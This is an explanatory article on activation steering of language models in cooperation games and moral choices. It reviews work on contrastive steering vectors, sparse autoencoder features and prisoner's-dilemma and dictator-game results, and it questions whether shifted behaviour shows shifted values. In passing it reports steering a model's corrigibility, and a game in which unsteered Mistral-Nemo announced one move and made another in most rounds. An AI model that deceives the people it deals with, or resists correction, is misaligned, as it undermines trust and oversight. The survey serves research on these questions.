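# Steering cooperation and moral judgement in language models by activation addition, and what it shows about value alignment

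## Activation addition, social dilemmas and the difference between behaviour and values

Activation addition, or activation steering, changes what a language model writes by adding a fixed list of numbers, called a steering vector, to the model's internal state while it runs. The prompt and the model's trained weights stay the same. Researchers first used the method to change the topic and tone of text. They have since used it to change how models play the small games economists use to study cooperation, how much money models share, and how models judge moral cases.

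Suppose a model defects in the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players can cooperate or defect. A researcher computes a vector from cooperative and uncooperative text and adds it to the model's activations, and the model now cooperates when given the same prompt. This change in behaviour does not show whether the model's values have changed. The model may now give more weight to the other player's interests, in which case it should also cooperate in games that nobody tested. Or it may just have a stronger tendency to print the word "Cooperate", in which case it may cooperate only where that word is one of the options. Both changes would produce the same result in this experiment, so anyone who hoped to make a model trustworthy by steering it would need other evidence to tell them apart.

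### How a steering vector works

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. At each token position the model keeps a vector of numbers called the residual stream, which passes through a stack of layers. Each layer reads the vector and adds its output to it. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a score for every token in its vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities.

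Steering changes the residual stream at a layer of the researcher's choice:

h′ = h + αv

Here h is the residual stream at that layer, v is the steering vector and α is a number that sets the steering strength. The remaining layers use h′ instead of h. A positive α pushes the model towards the trait the vector is named after, and a negative α pushes it away.

In *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) introduced activation addition, which adds numbers to a model's internal state. They suggested that it works because a concept corresponds to a direction in the space of internal states, and this direction stays roughly the same from one text to another. Moving the state along it should then strengthen the concept. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) lists the method's practical advantages: it usually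 needs less data than fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples), leaves the model's parameters unchanged and takes little compute to run, although its reliability varies.

Turner and colleagues built each vector from a single pair of prompts. For affection, they recorded the residual stream at one layer while the model processed "Love", then subtracted the recording for "Hate". They multiplied the difference by the steering strength, α, and added it to the residual stream near the start of a new prompt. GPT-2-XL, a 2019 model whose residual stream holds 1,600 numbers, continued "I hate you because" with an insult when unsteered, but with a declaration of love when the vector was added. A vector made from "Love" and a blank prompt left the insults in place, presumably because it contained much besides affection. Steering too strongly made the text worse, and a vector for weddings at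 α = 100 gave barely grammatical output.

Turner and colleagues tested whether adding such a vector merely amounts to adding a word to the prompt. They used a vector for anger ("Anger" minus "Calm"), recorded at layer 20, which made the model's text angrier. They then took the model's input representations of the two words, before any layer had processed them, and added their difference at layer 20 instead. This had at most a very small effect, so most of the anger vector's effect came from what the earlier layers had computed from the words.

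One pair of prompts gives a noisy vector. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, replaced the pair with hundreds of them, and their recipe, contrastive activation addition (CAA), became the common one. Each pair consists of a two-option question followed by an answer letter. One copy ends with the letter of the answer that shows the behaviour, the other with the letter of its opposite. In a question about corrigibility, the willingness to accept correction, the developers propose to make the model speak in more slang, and the options are to consent or to refuse. For N questions q₁ to q_N, the vector is the average difference

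v = (1/N) Σ [a(qᵢ, positive answer) − a(qᵢ, negative answer)]

where a(…) is the residual stream at the answer letter, at one chosen layer. The question is identical in both copies, so the subtraction removes most of what the question itself contributes. Averaging then dilutes whatever is peculiar to any one question.

Panickssery and colleagues added the vector at every position after the user's prompt and measured the probability of the answer that matched the behaviour, over 50 questions not used to build the vector. In the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 Chat, the probability of the corrigible answer was 0.57 without steering, 0.83 at α = 1 and 0.45 at α = −1. For sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, the probability was 0.63 without steering and fell in both directions, to 0.56 at α = −1 and 0.60 at α = 1. Later work often cites the conference version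 of this paper, Rimsky, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), where the first author appears under a different surname.

Experiments on games have adapted the method to longer texts. To get a vector for altruism, Sun and Zhang (2026), in *Persona Vectors in Games*, had a model answer 50 moral dilemmas under five instructions that encouraged altruism and five that discouraged it. Another language model, acting as a judge, rated each response from 0 to 100. They kept the pairs in which the altruistic response scored at least 50 and the other below 50, averaged the residual stream over all the tokens of each response, and took the mean difference.

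A sparse autoencoder (SAE) supplies vectors in another way. It is an auxiliary network that learns to rebuild the residual stream from a much longer list of numbers, most of them zero at any moment:

z = σ(hW_enc + b_enc)

ĥ = zW_dec + b_dec

The encoder turns h into the list z, using a function σ that sets weak entries to zero, and the decoder turns z back into an approximation ĥ. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises the number of non-zero entries. Each entry of z is a feature, which tends to respond to one recognisable concept. To steer with feature j, a researcher takes row j of W_dec as the vector v and applies the same formula as before, as *No Matter Who You Are* (2026) does in its study of sycophancy. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) explain in *Steering LLMs?* that the vector comes from the decoder because the decoder's weights write the concept back into the residual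 stream, while the encoder's weights detect the concept and may pick up other signals too.

The researcher still has to find the right feature among many thousands. *A Coin Flip Per Token* (2026) ranks features by how strongly they distinguish the target behaviour, adds up the decoder rows of the highest-ranking ones and rescales the sum to length one.

Steering strengths are hard to compare across experiments because models differ in the size of their activations. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) reports an average residual-stream length of about 1,577 in a Qwen model, 772 in a Gemma model and 35 in a Llama model, each at the layer under study. Adding a vector of length one with α = 10 therefore shifts the stream by more than a quarter of its average length in the Llama model, but by less than one per cent in the Qwen model.

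The 2023 and 2024 papers introduced the method but are no longer the state of the art. *Steering Geometry* (2026) tests several newer techniques on human values, including rotating the internal state instead of adding to it, and training the vector on preferred and rejected answers. In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared 23 methods on two Gemma 2 models. No activation steering method affected its target more strongly than a written instruction without also causing greater side effects, and plain mean differences and SAE features generally did worse than trained vectors. Jørgensen and Hansen found that better feature labels improve SAE steering considerably, but it still trailed prompting. Sun and Zhang's altruism vector is a plain mean difference, so a weak result from it may be due as much to how the vector was made as to the model.

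### From a vector to a move

When a model has to answer "Cooperate" or "Defect", what counts is the gap between the scores of those two words. Call the scores s_C and s_D, and the gap d = s_C − s_D. Leaving all other tokens aside, the probability of cooperating is

P(Cooperate) = e^(s_C) / (e^(s_C) + e^(s_D)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d))

A gap of zero gives an even chance, a positive gap favours cooperation and a negative one favours defection.

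Suppose a model's residual stream has only two numbers, and we steer it after the last layer. The model computes the gap d as 0.6 times the first number minus the second. Without steering, h = (1, 1), so d = −0.4 and the model cooperates with probability 0.40. If the steering vector is v = (1, 0.1), adding αv raises d by (0.6 × 1 − 0.1)α = 0.5α.

| α | h′ | d | P(Cooperate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | (−1, 0.8) | −1.4 | 0.20 |
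| 0 | (1, 1) | −0.4 | 0.40 |
| 2 | (3, 1.2) | 0.6 | 0.65 |
| 4 | (5, 1.4) | 1.6 | 0.83 |

Equal steps in α change the gap by equal amounts, but they change the probability less and less as it approaches 1. If the experimenter records only the more likely move, the model defects at every α below 0.8 and cooperates at every α above it, so a gradual change inside the model looks like a sudden switch. A vector can also change the state without affecting the choice. For example, the vector (1, 0.6) adds 0.6 − 0.6 = 0 to the gap, so it would leave the probability at 0.40 at any strength.

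Real experiments usually steer at a middle layer, so the later layers transform the added vector before it reaches the scores, and d need not rise in proportion to α. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026), in *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, calculate P(Cooperate) from the two action words in the same way. Without steering, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's P(Cooperate) averaged 0.393 on their prompts, which corresponds to a gap of about −0.43.

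This arithmetic does not show why a shift occurs. A vector could add 1 to the gap by favouring the word "Cooperate" wherever it is a possible answer, or by changing how the later layers weigh the payoffs in the prompt. The probability would be the same in both cases.

### The games

The prisoner's dilemma gets its name from a story about two prisoners who must each decide, separately, whether to confess. In the version that Lekeas and Stamatopoulos use, the payoffs are as follows, with the row player's first:

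| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Defect | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the other player cooperates, a player gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If the other player defects, a player gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defection is better in both cases, so game theorists say that it strictly dominates cooperation. Yet two players who follow this reasoning get 1 each when they could have had 3 each. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), the dilemma arises for any payoffs where the temptation to defect alone (here 5) exceeds the reward for mutual cooperation (3), which exceeds the punishment for mutual defection (1), which exceeds the payoff of a lone cooperator (0).

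A Nash equilibrium is an outcome from which no player can gain by changing only their own move. Mutual defection is the only one in this game. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium because either player could switch to defection and get 5 instead of 3. This game is a social dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting whatever the others do, yet all do better if all cooperate than if all defect.

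Repeating the game changes the reasoning, because a player can reward or punish what the other did before. Suppose that after each round there is a probability p of another. One player follows a strategy called GRIM, which cooperates until the other player defects and then defects in every later round. Against GRIM, steady cooperation earns 3 per round, for an expected total of 3/(1 − p). Defecting from the start earns 5 in the first round and 1 in every later round, for an expected total of 5 + p/(1 − p). Cooperation is at least as good when p is one half or more, and two players who both follow GRIM are then in equilibrium. A purely self-interested player can therefore have good reason to cooperate. If both players know which round is the last, the standard argument is that neither has anything to lose by defecting in that round, so neither has a reason to cooperate in the round before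 it, and so on back to the first. People do not always play that way. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, who devised the game at the RAND Corporation, had two colleagues play it a hundred times in 1950, and the pair did not settle into constant defection.

Repetition also makes it less clear what counts as good play. A player who always cooperates with a constant defector earns 0 in every round while the defector earns 5. Tit for tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move, loses only the opening round to such an opponent.

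Other games separate motives that the prisoner's dilemma mixes. In the dictator game, one player receives a sum, $100 in Sun and Zhang's version, and decides how much to give to a second player, who must accept the decision. A purely self-interested player would give nothing. In the ultimatum game, the second player can refuse the proposed split, in which case both get nothing, so a large offer may come from generosity or from fear of refusal. In the trust game, the first player sends money to the second, who receives three times that amount and decides how much to return. The first player may send a lot out of kindness, or only because they expect a profit.

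The public goods game extends the prisoner's dilemma to a group. Each member can pay into a common pot, which the organiser multiplies and divides equally among everyone. If four people share a pot that doubles, each dollar a member pays in returns two dollars to the group but only 50 cents to that member. Sun and Zhang use a related game in which two players fish the same lake, and the stock collapses if they take more than 100 fish between them.

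In the stag hunt, two hunters do best by going after a stag together, which gives each a payoff of 4 in Lekeas and Stamatopoulos's version. A hunter who goes after a hare gets a smaller payoff but doesn't need help. Both hunting stag is a Nash equilibrium, and so is both hunting hare. A player who expects the partner to hunt stag does best by joining in, so cooperation here requires confidence in the other player but no sacrifice. A steering vector that raised cooperation in the stag hunt but left dictator giving unchanged would look more like a vector for optimism about others than one for altruism.

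### Behavioural shift and value alignment

A behavioural shift is a change in what a model does on the measured task, whatever the cause and whether or not the change extends to other tasks. An experimenter can establish one by running the same prompts with and without the vector, and preferably also with a random vector of the same length, to check that not just any disturbance of that size has the same effect. A model is value-aligned if the intended values guide what it does across situations, so producing the intended output on a single task cannot establish alignment.

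Papers on steering often use the language of values more freely. Turner and colleagues speculated in 2023 that activation addition changes the model's "currently active mixture of goals and priorities". *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (2026) builds steering vectors for the basic human values catalogued by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, using pairs of answers in which one strongly expresses a value and the other does not. It describes this as extending steering to value alignment, a phrase that here refers to the aim of the work. Answers that express a value more strongly show a change in behaviour, but whether they also reflect value alignment depends on what the model does in other situations.

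The prisoner's dilemma offers a simple way to model a change in values. Suppose a player counts each point for the other player as worth w points of its own. Against a cooperator, cooperating is then worth 3 + 3w and defecting 5, so cooperation is better if w is more than two thirds. Against a defector, cooperating is worth 5w and defecting 1 + w, so cooperation is better if w is more than one quarter. A player with w above two thirds will therefore cooperate whatever the other does. Such a player should also respond to changes in the payoffs. With w = 0.8, mutual cooperation is worth 5.4, so raising the temptation payoff from 5 to 6 would make defecting against a cooperator the better choice. The names of the moves should make no difference, since they are not part of the calculation.

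Lekeas and Stamatopoulos tested whether cooperation depended on the names given to the game and its moves. When asked for a move without any reasoning, three unsteered models (Llama-3-70B, Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen2.5-72B) cooperated in all 50 rounds. They still did so after the researchers removed the name of the game and rescaled the payoffs, but not after the words "Cooperate" and "Defect" were replaced with neutral labels. In 48 randomly generated games with neutral wording, none of the models settled into constant cooperation in any dilemma. A player who cared about the other's points would have had the same reasons to cooperate under neutral labels. A steering vector that raised cooperation only under the original labels would therefore have changed a model's behaviour without aligning its values, however "value" is defined.

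The models may simply have understood the relabelled games less well, since they did not play them well by the standard of self-interest either. The best of them, Qwen2.5-72B, came close to a Nash equilibrium in only 42% of the 48 games, and Llama-3-70B in none. A model might have some concern for the other player but fail to see which move would help. Even so, value alignment by definition requires guidance across situations, and a concern that has no effect until the word "Cooperate" appears in the prompt does not provide it.

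## Steering choices in the prisoner's dilemma

A steering experiment measures a change from a model's unsteered behaviour, which in the prisoner's dilemma varies widely between language models. Some defect in nearly every round, while others cooperate most of the time. This baseline also depends on the prompt, and sometimes a change in the prompt's layout is enough to shift it.

### How models play without steering

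The broadest recent comparison, Affonso's *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026), covers 25 models from seven developers and 38 games, most of which last ten rounds. Each prompt described the payoffs in words, gave the number of rounds and labelled the moves with neutral letters such as J and F, so the word "cooperate" could not sway the choice. Ten of the games test cooperation, including four versions of the prisoner's dilemma and three public goods games. Cooperation rates in these ten games were 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano and 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. Affonso cites an average of about 37% for people playing a single round of the prisoner's dilemma.

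Nine of the larger models, including Claude Opus 4.6, played only against fixed strategies such as tit for tat, with one trial for each combination of game and strategy. The other sixteen, mostly cheaper models, also played one another. This difference in opponents cannot explain most of the spread, because those sixteen alone ranged from 1.5% to 56.8%.

Cooperation also changed sharply between generations. It fell among OpenAI's small models from 50.3% in GPT-4o Mini to 6.3% in GPT-5 Mini, and rose among Google's Flash models from 8.3% in Gemini 2.0 to 56.8% in Gemini 3. Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, ran seven tournaments in which language models played the repeated prisoner's dilemma against classic strategies and each other. They concluded from almost 32,000 decisions that Google's models were ruthless, while OpenAI's kept cooperating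 even when it hurt them badly. Five of the seven tournaments used GPT-4o Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and Affonso also found GPT-4o Mini the more cooperative of the two, at 50.3% against 28.5%. The order reversed with GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 3 Flash. Both studies may be right about the models they tested, but a company's models do not all play the same way, and a steering result from one model may not carry over even to its successor.

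Models also differ in when they cooperate. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated in 92.8% of rounds after its opponent had cooperated and in 4.5% after its opponent had defected, which is close to tit for tat. Llama 3.3 70B cooperated more often after a defection (22.2%) than after cooperation (14.3%). Gemini 3 Pro's cooperation rate began at 86.9%, stayed above 54% through round 9 and dropped to zero in round 10, the last, when its opponent could no longer punish it. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated in 56.9% of final rounds. Affonso suggests that Claude may treat cooperation as an end in itself, but adds that it may simply not reason backward from the last round. So even without steering, it is hard to infer a model's values from its moves.

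*Nicer Than Humans* (Fontana, Pierri and Aiello, 2024) tested older models and varied the opponent more systematically. Three models played 100-round games against opponents that cooperated at random with a fixed probability. Llama 3 70B cooperated less than 30% of the time with every opponent that sometimes defected, and almost always with one that never did. Llama 2 70B switched from mostly defecting to mostly cooperating when its opponent cooperated in roughly two rounds out of three. Against an opponent that always defected, Llama 2 stopped cooperating within about ten rounds when the prompt contained the complete history, but it gradually returned to cooperating and always cooperated after round 50. When the prompt contained only the last ten rounds, it kept defecting. Its apparent forgiveness was therefore probably due at least partly to difficulty with long prompts.

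In *Playing repeated games with large language models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues found GPT-4 much less forgiving in ten-round games. If the other player defected once, GPT-4 never cooperated again, even though that player cooperated in every later round. Most changes to the prompt's labels, currency or cover story made little difference. But GPT-4 did resume cooperating when the researchers told it that other players sometimes make mistakes.

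Other models can be far more sensitive to presentation. In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) told GPT-5.2 to act as a strategic player who maximises its own payoff. They wrote this description as a paragraph, a bulleted list and a table, keeping the meaning the same. When two copies of the model played each other for ten rounds, they cooperated 76 percentage points less often with the bulleted list than with the paragraph. Changing the layout made a similar difference in Claude Haiku 4.5 (77 points), a smaller one in Gemini 2.5 Flash (36) and almost none in DeepSeek-V3.2 (1). Describing the game in moral terms raised cooperation, while the format of the game history had little effect.

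Even with neutral labels, the order of the moves can make results hard to interpret. In a small student project, *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models*, Gao and Raffo (2026) called the moves blue and yellow. Qwen 2.5 7B chose blue, the cooperative move, in all 100 rounds, whether or not its partner changed. But the prompt listed blue first, so the model may just have been choosing the first option.

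Changing the prompt's layout can therefore shift a model's choices as much as the steering described below. Running the same prompt with and without a steering vector controls for layout, but it does not show that the effect would be as large with a different prompt.

### Personality vectors in Mistral-Nemo

Ong, Lye and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Cooperative Personalities in Multi-agent Contexts through Personality Steering with Representation Engineering*, tried to change how a model plays this game by steering its personality. They used the Big Five, the traits psychologists commonly use to describe personality: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Agreeable people are kind and trusting, and conscientious people are reliable and plan ahead. They first had three small open models play the game unsteered, and median cooperation rates ranged from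 0.10 for Gemma 2 9B to 0.70 for Llama 3.1 8B. They chose the third model, Mistral-Nemo, a 12-billion-parameter model from 2024, for steering.

To make the agreeableness vector, Ong and colleagues took a set of neutral, unfinished texts and put a description of the model's personality in front of each, as 100% agreeable in one version and 0% agreeable in the other. They recorded the activations for both versions and subtracted one from the other. They then took the first principal component, which is the direction along which the differences varied most, whereas contrastive activation addition would average the differences. They multiplied the result by 3.5 and added it at a band of middle layers for every token the model generated.

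The prompt named the game and gave the payoffs as years in prison. If both players cooperate, each serves 1 year, and if both defect, each serves 3. If only one defects, that player goes free and the other serves 5. Mistral-Nemo had to reason step by step in writing before it answered "cooperate" or "defect". Each game lasted ten rounds.

In the first set-up it played against an opponent that always defected, one that always cooperated, and random opponents that defected with a probability of 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7. These are the medians for three of the measures:

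| Measure | Opponent | Unsteered | With agreeableness added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploitability rate: how often the model cooperates with a defector | Always defects | 0.00 | 0.44 |
| Forgiveness rate: how often it cooperates once the opponent has returned to cooperation after a defection | Random | 0.00 | 0.75 |
| Retaliation rate: how often it answers a defection by defecting | Random | 1.00 | 0.25 |

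The fourth measure, the troublemaking rate, is how often the model defected against the constant cooperator after that opponent had cooperated in the previous round. Its median was zero when the researchers added the vector for agreeableness, conscientiousness or openness.

The changes in forgiveness and retaliation could both reflect a general rise in cooperation, with no change in how the model responds to being wronged. A player that ignored its opponent and cooperated at random in three rounds out of four would have a forgiveness rate of 0.75 and a retaliation rate of 0.25, the same as the agreeable model's medians. However, that player would also cooperate with a constant defector 75% of the time. The agreeable model did so only 44% of the time (its exploitability rate), which suggests that it still responded to its opponent to some extent.

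Those cooperative moves led to longer sentences. Against a constant defector, a player serves 5 years for each round in which it cooperates and 3 for each round in which it defects. Over ten rounds, a player that cooperates 44% of the time serves about 39 years, compared with 30 for a player that always defects.

In the second set-up, the players exchanged messages before they moved, using only the words "cooperate" and "defect". The opponent announced a randomly chosen move. Mistral-Nemo then announced a move and chose its actual move, after which the opponent could change its move. Ong and colleagues counted a lie whenever Mistral-Nemo's actual move differed from its announcement. The median lying rate was 0.70 without steering. With agreeableness added, it fell to 0.00 against an "altruistic" opponent and 0.10 against a "selfish" one. With conscientiousness added, the rates were 0.10 and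 0.20.

Ong and colleagues conclude that the two traits promote honesty whatever the opponent does, but their definition of lying allows a simpler explanation. Their altruistic opponent always ends up matching the move Mistral-Nemo announced, so a self-interested player does best by announcing cooperation and then defecting, which counts as a lie. Their selfish opponent always ends up defecting, so the announcement makes no difference. A player that answers "cooperate" for both its announcement and its move never lies to either opponent, so steering that merely made "cooperate" a more likely answer would also have lowered the lying rate. It would be better evidence of honesty if the steered model still defected but announced that it would.

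In the third set-up, both players were copies of Mistral-Nemo, and the researchers steered each one's personality. Two agreeable players served 60% fewer years in total than two unsteered ones. This is close to the largest possible reduction, because a pair serves 60 years for ten rounds of mutual defection and 20 for ten rounds of mutual cooperation. Since no pair can serve less than 20 years, the unsteered pair must have served at least 50, so they cooperated with each other in at most a quarter of rounds. The agreeable pair served at most 24 years, so they cooperated with each other in at least about 87% of rounds.

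Agreeable and conscientious players nevertheless had the worst individual scores. The score was the difference between a player's own sentence and its partner's, so it penalised anyone who cooperated with a defector. It also did not reflect the benefit of pairing two agreeable players. Their sentences were nearly equal, so they scored close to zero, although each served on average only 40% as long as a player in the unsteered pair.

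The researchers also published samples of the model's reasoning, which show that steering changed the reasoning as well as the final answer. With agreeableness added, the model praised a history of "kindness and harmony". With conscientiousness added, it argued that cooperating was best in the long run even if the other prisoner always defected, although under these payoffs that means serving 5 years in each round instead of 3. The unsteered model also made mistakes. In one sample, it expected to serve a year for defecting against a cooperator, when it would have gone free. These explanations are a poor guide to how the model weighed the payoffs.

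Ong and colleagues chose a steering strength of 3.5 "to maximize the steering effect", and they report no comparison with a random vector of the same length. They tested one payoff table and did not rename the moves. Agreeableness and conscientiousness had similar effects on lying and on joint prison time, even though psychologists treat them as separate traits. The two traits' vectors may share a component, perhaps one as broad as good character.

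### Sparse autoencoder features and coloured moves

In *Interpretable Risk Mitigation in LLM Agent Systems*, Chojnacki (2025) presents the dilemma as a choice between two investment projects, green and blue, and avoids the words "cooperate" and "defect" in the prompt. Green is the cooperative choice. If both partners choose green, each earns $5, and if both choose blue, each earns $3. If they differ, the one who chose blue earns $7 and the other earns nothing.

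Chojnacki first had an unsteered model, Mixtral 8x7B, play full games with very little randomness in its output. Against a partner that never defected, its defection rate was around 0.2 in some games and around 0.8 in others, although the prompt was the same. To avoid this variation, the steering experiments replaced full games with fixed three-round histories. Each round has four possible outcomes, so there are 4³ = 64 possible histories. Chojnacki gave the model each one and recorded the probability that the next word would be "blue". The average over all 64 is the defection probability. Without steering, it was about 55% for two small Google models, Gemma-2B and Gemma 2 2B, and about 70% for Llama 3 8B.

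The steering vectors were features of a sparse autoencoder (SAE). The SAE for Gemma-2B has 16,384 features, and Chojnacki kept the 2,339 that were active on at least one token of the prompt. Adding and subtracting each one in all 64 histories took almost 300,000 runs. Chojnacki chose steering strengths at which "green" and "blue" together still had nearly all the probability, which ruled out vectors that merely stopped the model from giving a sensible answer.

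The table gives the average defection probability for the features that Chojnacki highlights. The feature names are Chojnacki's interpretations of the text that activates each feature.

| Feature | Model | Unsteered (approx.) | Feature added | Feature subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green | Gemma-2B | 55% | 23% | 95% |
| Blue | Gemma-2B | 55% | 80% | 4% |
| Sacrifice | Gemma-2B | 55% | 22% | 69% |
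| Change | Gemma-2B | 55% | 47% | 84% |
| Trust | Gemma-2B | 55% | 47% | 50% |
| Environment | Gemma 2 2B | 55% | 34% | 84% |
| Environment | Llama 3 8B | 70% | 42% | 95% |
| Blue | Llama 3 8B | 70% | 81% | 27% |
| Good/bad faith | Llama 3 8B | 70% | 47% | 75% |

Chojnacki's main result, a 28-percentage-point drop in defection from steering with the good-faith feature, is the difference between adding the feature (47% defection) and subtracting it (75%). Compared with the unsteered model, adding it lowered defection by only about 23 points, and subtracting it raised defection by about 5. For "sacrifice", the 47-point difference consists of a fall of about 33 points when the feature is added and a rise of about 14 when it is subtracted. The change from the unsteered rate is the relevant measure for anyone who wants a more cooperative model, since they would not deploy the model with the feature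 subtracted.

Even the direction of the good-faith effect is uncertain. The paper's main text gives the figures in the table, but its appendix reverses them, with 75% defection when the feature is added and 47% when it is subtracted. If the appendix is right, adding the feature made Llama 3 defect slightly more than it did without steering. We can't tell from the feature's name which version is right, because the feature responds to mentions of both good faith and bad faith. The appendix also reverses the figures for "trust", though the gap is only 3 points.

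The colour features had the largest effects in Gemma-2B, with gaps of 72 points for "green" and 76 for "blue". Chojnacki included them to check that the method works, since a vector for the word "green" should make the answer "green" more likely. These effects also show that the defection probability can change greatly for a reason unrelated to the partner or the money, so a large shift is not in itself a sign that a vector has affected anything like cooperativeness.

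Chojnacki describes the "environment" feature as an unexpected concept that affects choices in both the Gemma and Llama families. A likely explanation is that "green", the word for the cooperative move here, also means environmentally friendly, so a vector for the environment would make that word more likely. Chojnacki did not test this explanation. If it is correct, a feature unrelated to cooperation had a gap of 53 points in Llama 3, nearly twice that of the good-faith feature. The "sacrifice" feature could also affect choices through an association with a colour, or through the other concepts it responds to, which include hope, victims and opposition to violence.

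Searching through thousands of features also makes it harder to trust an explanation based on a feature's name. The large effects are not sampling errors, because Chojnacki calculated the probabilities directly for every history, but some may have nothing to do with cooperation. If one feature in a hundred had a gap of 25 points or more for an unrelated reason, there would be about 23 such features among the 2,339, and a researcher would probably find a few with moral-sounding names. The names were also an unreliable guide in this experiment, where "trust" had little effect and "change" had a gap of 37 points.

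The usual remedy is to choose a feature on one set of prompts and measure its effect on another. Chojnacki suggests that the good-faith feature may work beyond this game, but measured its effect only on the prompt used to find it. Unlike Ong and colleagues' experiment, the search provides many other vectors for comparison. In the Gemma models the average gap was close to zero, which suggests that a gap as large as that of "sacrifice" depends on the particular direction, not just on disturbing the model.

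### Why the moves changed

Both experiments compared runs that differed in the vector, so they give good evidence that steering changed the models' choices. The reason is harder to establish. A steered model may care more about the other player, expect more cooperation from them, or simply be more likely to produce a certain word.

Greater concern for the other player would produce a recognisable pattern of choices. Suppose again that a player counts the other's payoff at w times its own, and considers one round at a time. In Ong and colleagues' game, cooperating with a cooperator gives a weighted total of 1 + w years and defecting gives 5w, so cooperation is better if w is more than one quarter. Against a defector, cooperating gives 5 years and defecting gives 3 + 3w, so cooperation is better only if w is more than two thirds. With Chojnacki's payoffs, the two thresholds are 0.4 and 0.75.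 In either game, a player with w = 0.5 would cooperate with partners it expected to cooperate and defect against the rest. The agreeable Mistral-Nemo cooperated in 44% of its moves against an opponent that always defected, so moderate concern of this kind cannot be the whole explanation.

Optimism could explain those moves. A player who expects a defector to start cooperating may cooperate for selfish reasons, to benefit from later rounds. Akata and colleagues got GPT-4 to cooperate again just by telling it that players make mistakes, which gave it new information about its opponent but no new goal. In one of Ong and colleagues' samples, the agreeable model's output expressed hope that the other prisoner would "truly cooperate this time". Asking the steered model to predict its opponent's next move would help separate optimism from concern, but neither study reports doing so.

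The simplest explanation is that the words themselves affected the choices, and this is especially plausible for Ong and colleagues' experiment. Their prompt used "cooperate" throughout, and a vector for agreeableness may well favour such a friendly word. In *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, neutral labels were enough to end the steady cooperation of three unsteered models. Chojnacki's prompt avoids "cooperate" and "defect" by calling the cooperative project green and the selfish one blue, but colours have associations too. A second prompt with the colours swapped could have tested for this. A vector that made the model care more about its partner should then make "blue" more likely, while one that worked through the word "green" would make the model defect.

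## Steering generosity in money-sharing games

A vector that makes a model give more weight to other players' payoffs should also work in games other than the one it came from. To test this, researchers have built vectors from the dictator game, where the giver alone decides the split, and applied them to games with different rules. If the vectors also work there, that is the best behavioural evidence that steering affects something general. The evidence is weaker if the games share features unrelated to generosity, for example if the generous answer is always a larger number.

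Unsteered models often share generously. In *What Do LLMs Want?*, Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) found that most of the open models they tested offered close to half the money, while Gemma 3 offered nothing. As in the prisoner's dilemma, how much models cooperate depends on the prompt, and *Benevolent Dictators?* (2025) notes that even slight changes can significantly alter a model's decisions. In Cook and colleagues' tests, Llama 4 Scout gave about 45% when it was the player dividing the money, but recommended giving about 1% when it advised that player.

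Cook and colleagues fitted the offers with a standard economic model of inequality aversion, which helps explain such jumps. For a player who offers a share p of the money, up to half, the value of the offer is

v(p) = (1 − p) − g(1 − 2p)

where g measures how much the player dislikes getting more than the other. Each extra point offered costs the player one point of money but reduces the penalty for inequality by 2g points. Apart from random variation, the player therefore offers half if g is above one half and nothing if g is below it. Converted from logarithms, the estimates of g are about 1.8 for Mistral's 7B model, which usually offered close to half, and 0.17 for Llama 4 Maverick, which mostly offered little. If a model's g is close to one half, a slight push can change its gift from nothing to half, so a large change in dollars need not reflect a large change in preferences.

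### Finding the features behind a gift

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, studied the dictator game in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Their prompt told the model to divide $100 and to reply only with a whole number of dollars for the other player. They calculated the average gift from the probabilities of the valid amounts among the ten most likely next tokens, so the model wrote no reasoning before it answered.

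With a neutral prompt, the model gave 46.4% of the money on average, compared with about 28% for people. It gave 49.1% when the prompt described it as "a generous decision maker", and 22.1% when "selfish" replaced "generous". The word "selfish" lowered giving by 24.3 percentage points from the neutral level, while "generous" raised it by only 2.7. A vector built from the two prompts therefore mostly reflects the difference between selfishness and the model's ordinary behaviour, and reflects unusual generosity much less.

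Zhang and colleagues then looked for sparse autoencoder features that distinguished the two prompts. In each layer, they subtracted the residual stream at the last token of the "selfish" prompt from that of the "generous" prompt. A feature's score was the dot product of this difference with the feature's direction. They repeated the calculation with eight other pairs of prompts that used different sums of money, synonyms or phrasing. A feature qualified only if it was among the 1,000 highest-scoring active features in its layer for all nine pairs, always with the same sign. The candidates were the 2,048 qualifying features with the highest average scores, or 0.024% of the features in the model's 32 layers.

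To describe the candidate features, the researchers checked which other questions activated them. They labelled 328 features "System 2" because they were relatively more active on problems that required several reasoning steps, and 327 "System 1" because they were relatively more active on questions about sentiment, stereotypes and common misconceptions. The names come from theories of slow and fast thinking in people, but Zhang and colleagues do not suggest that the model thinks in these two ways.

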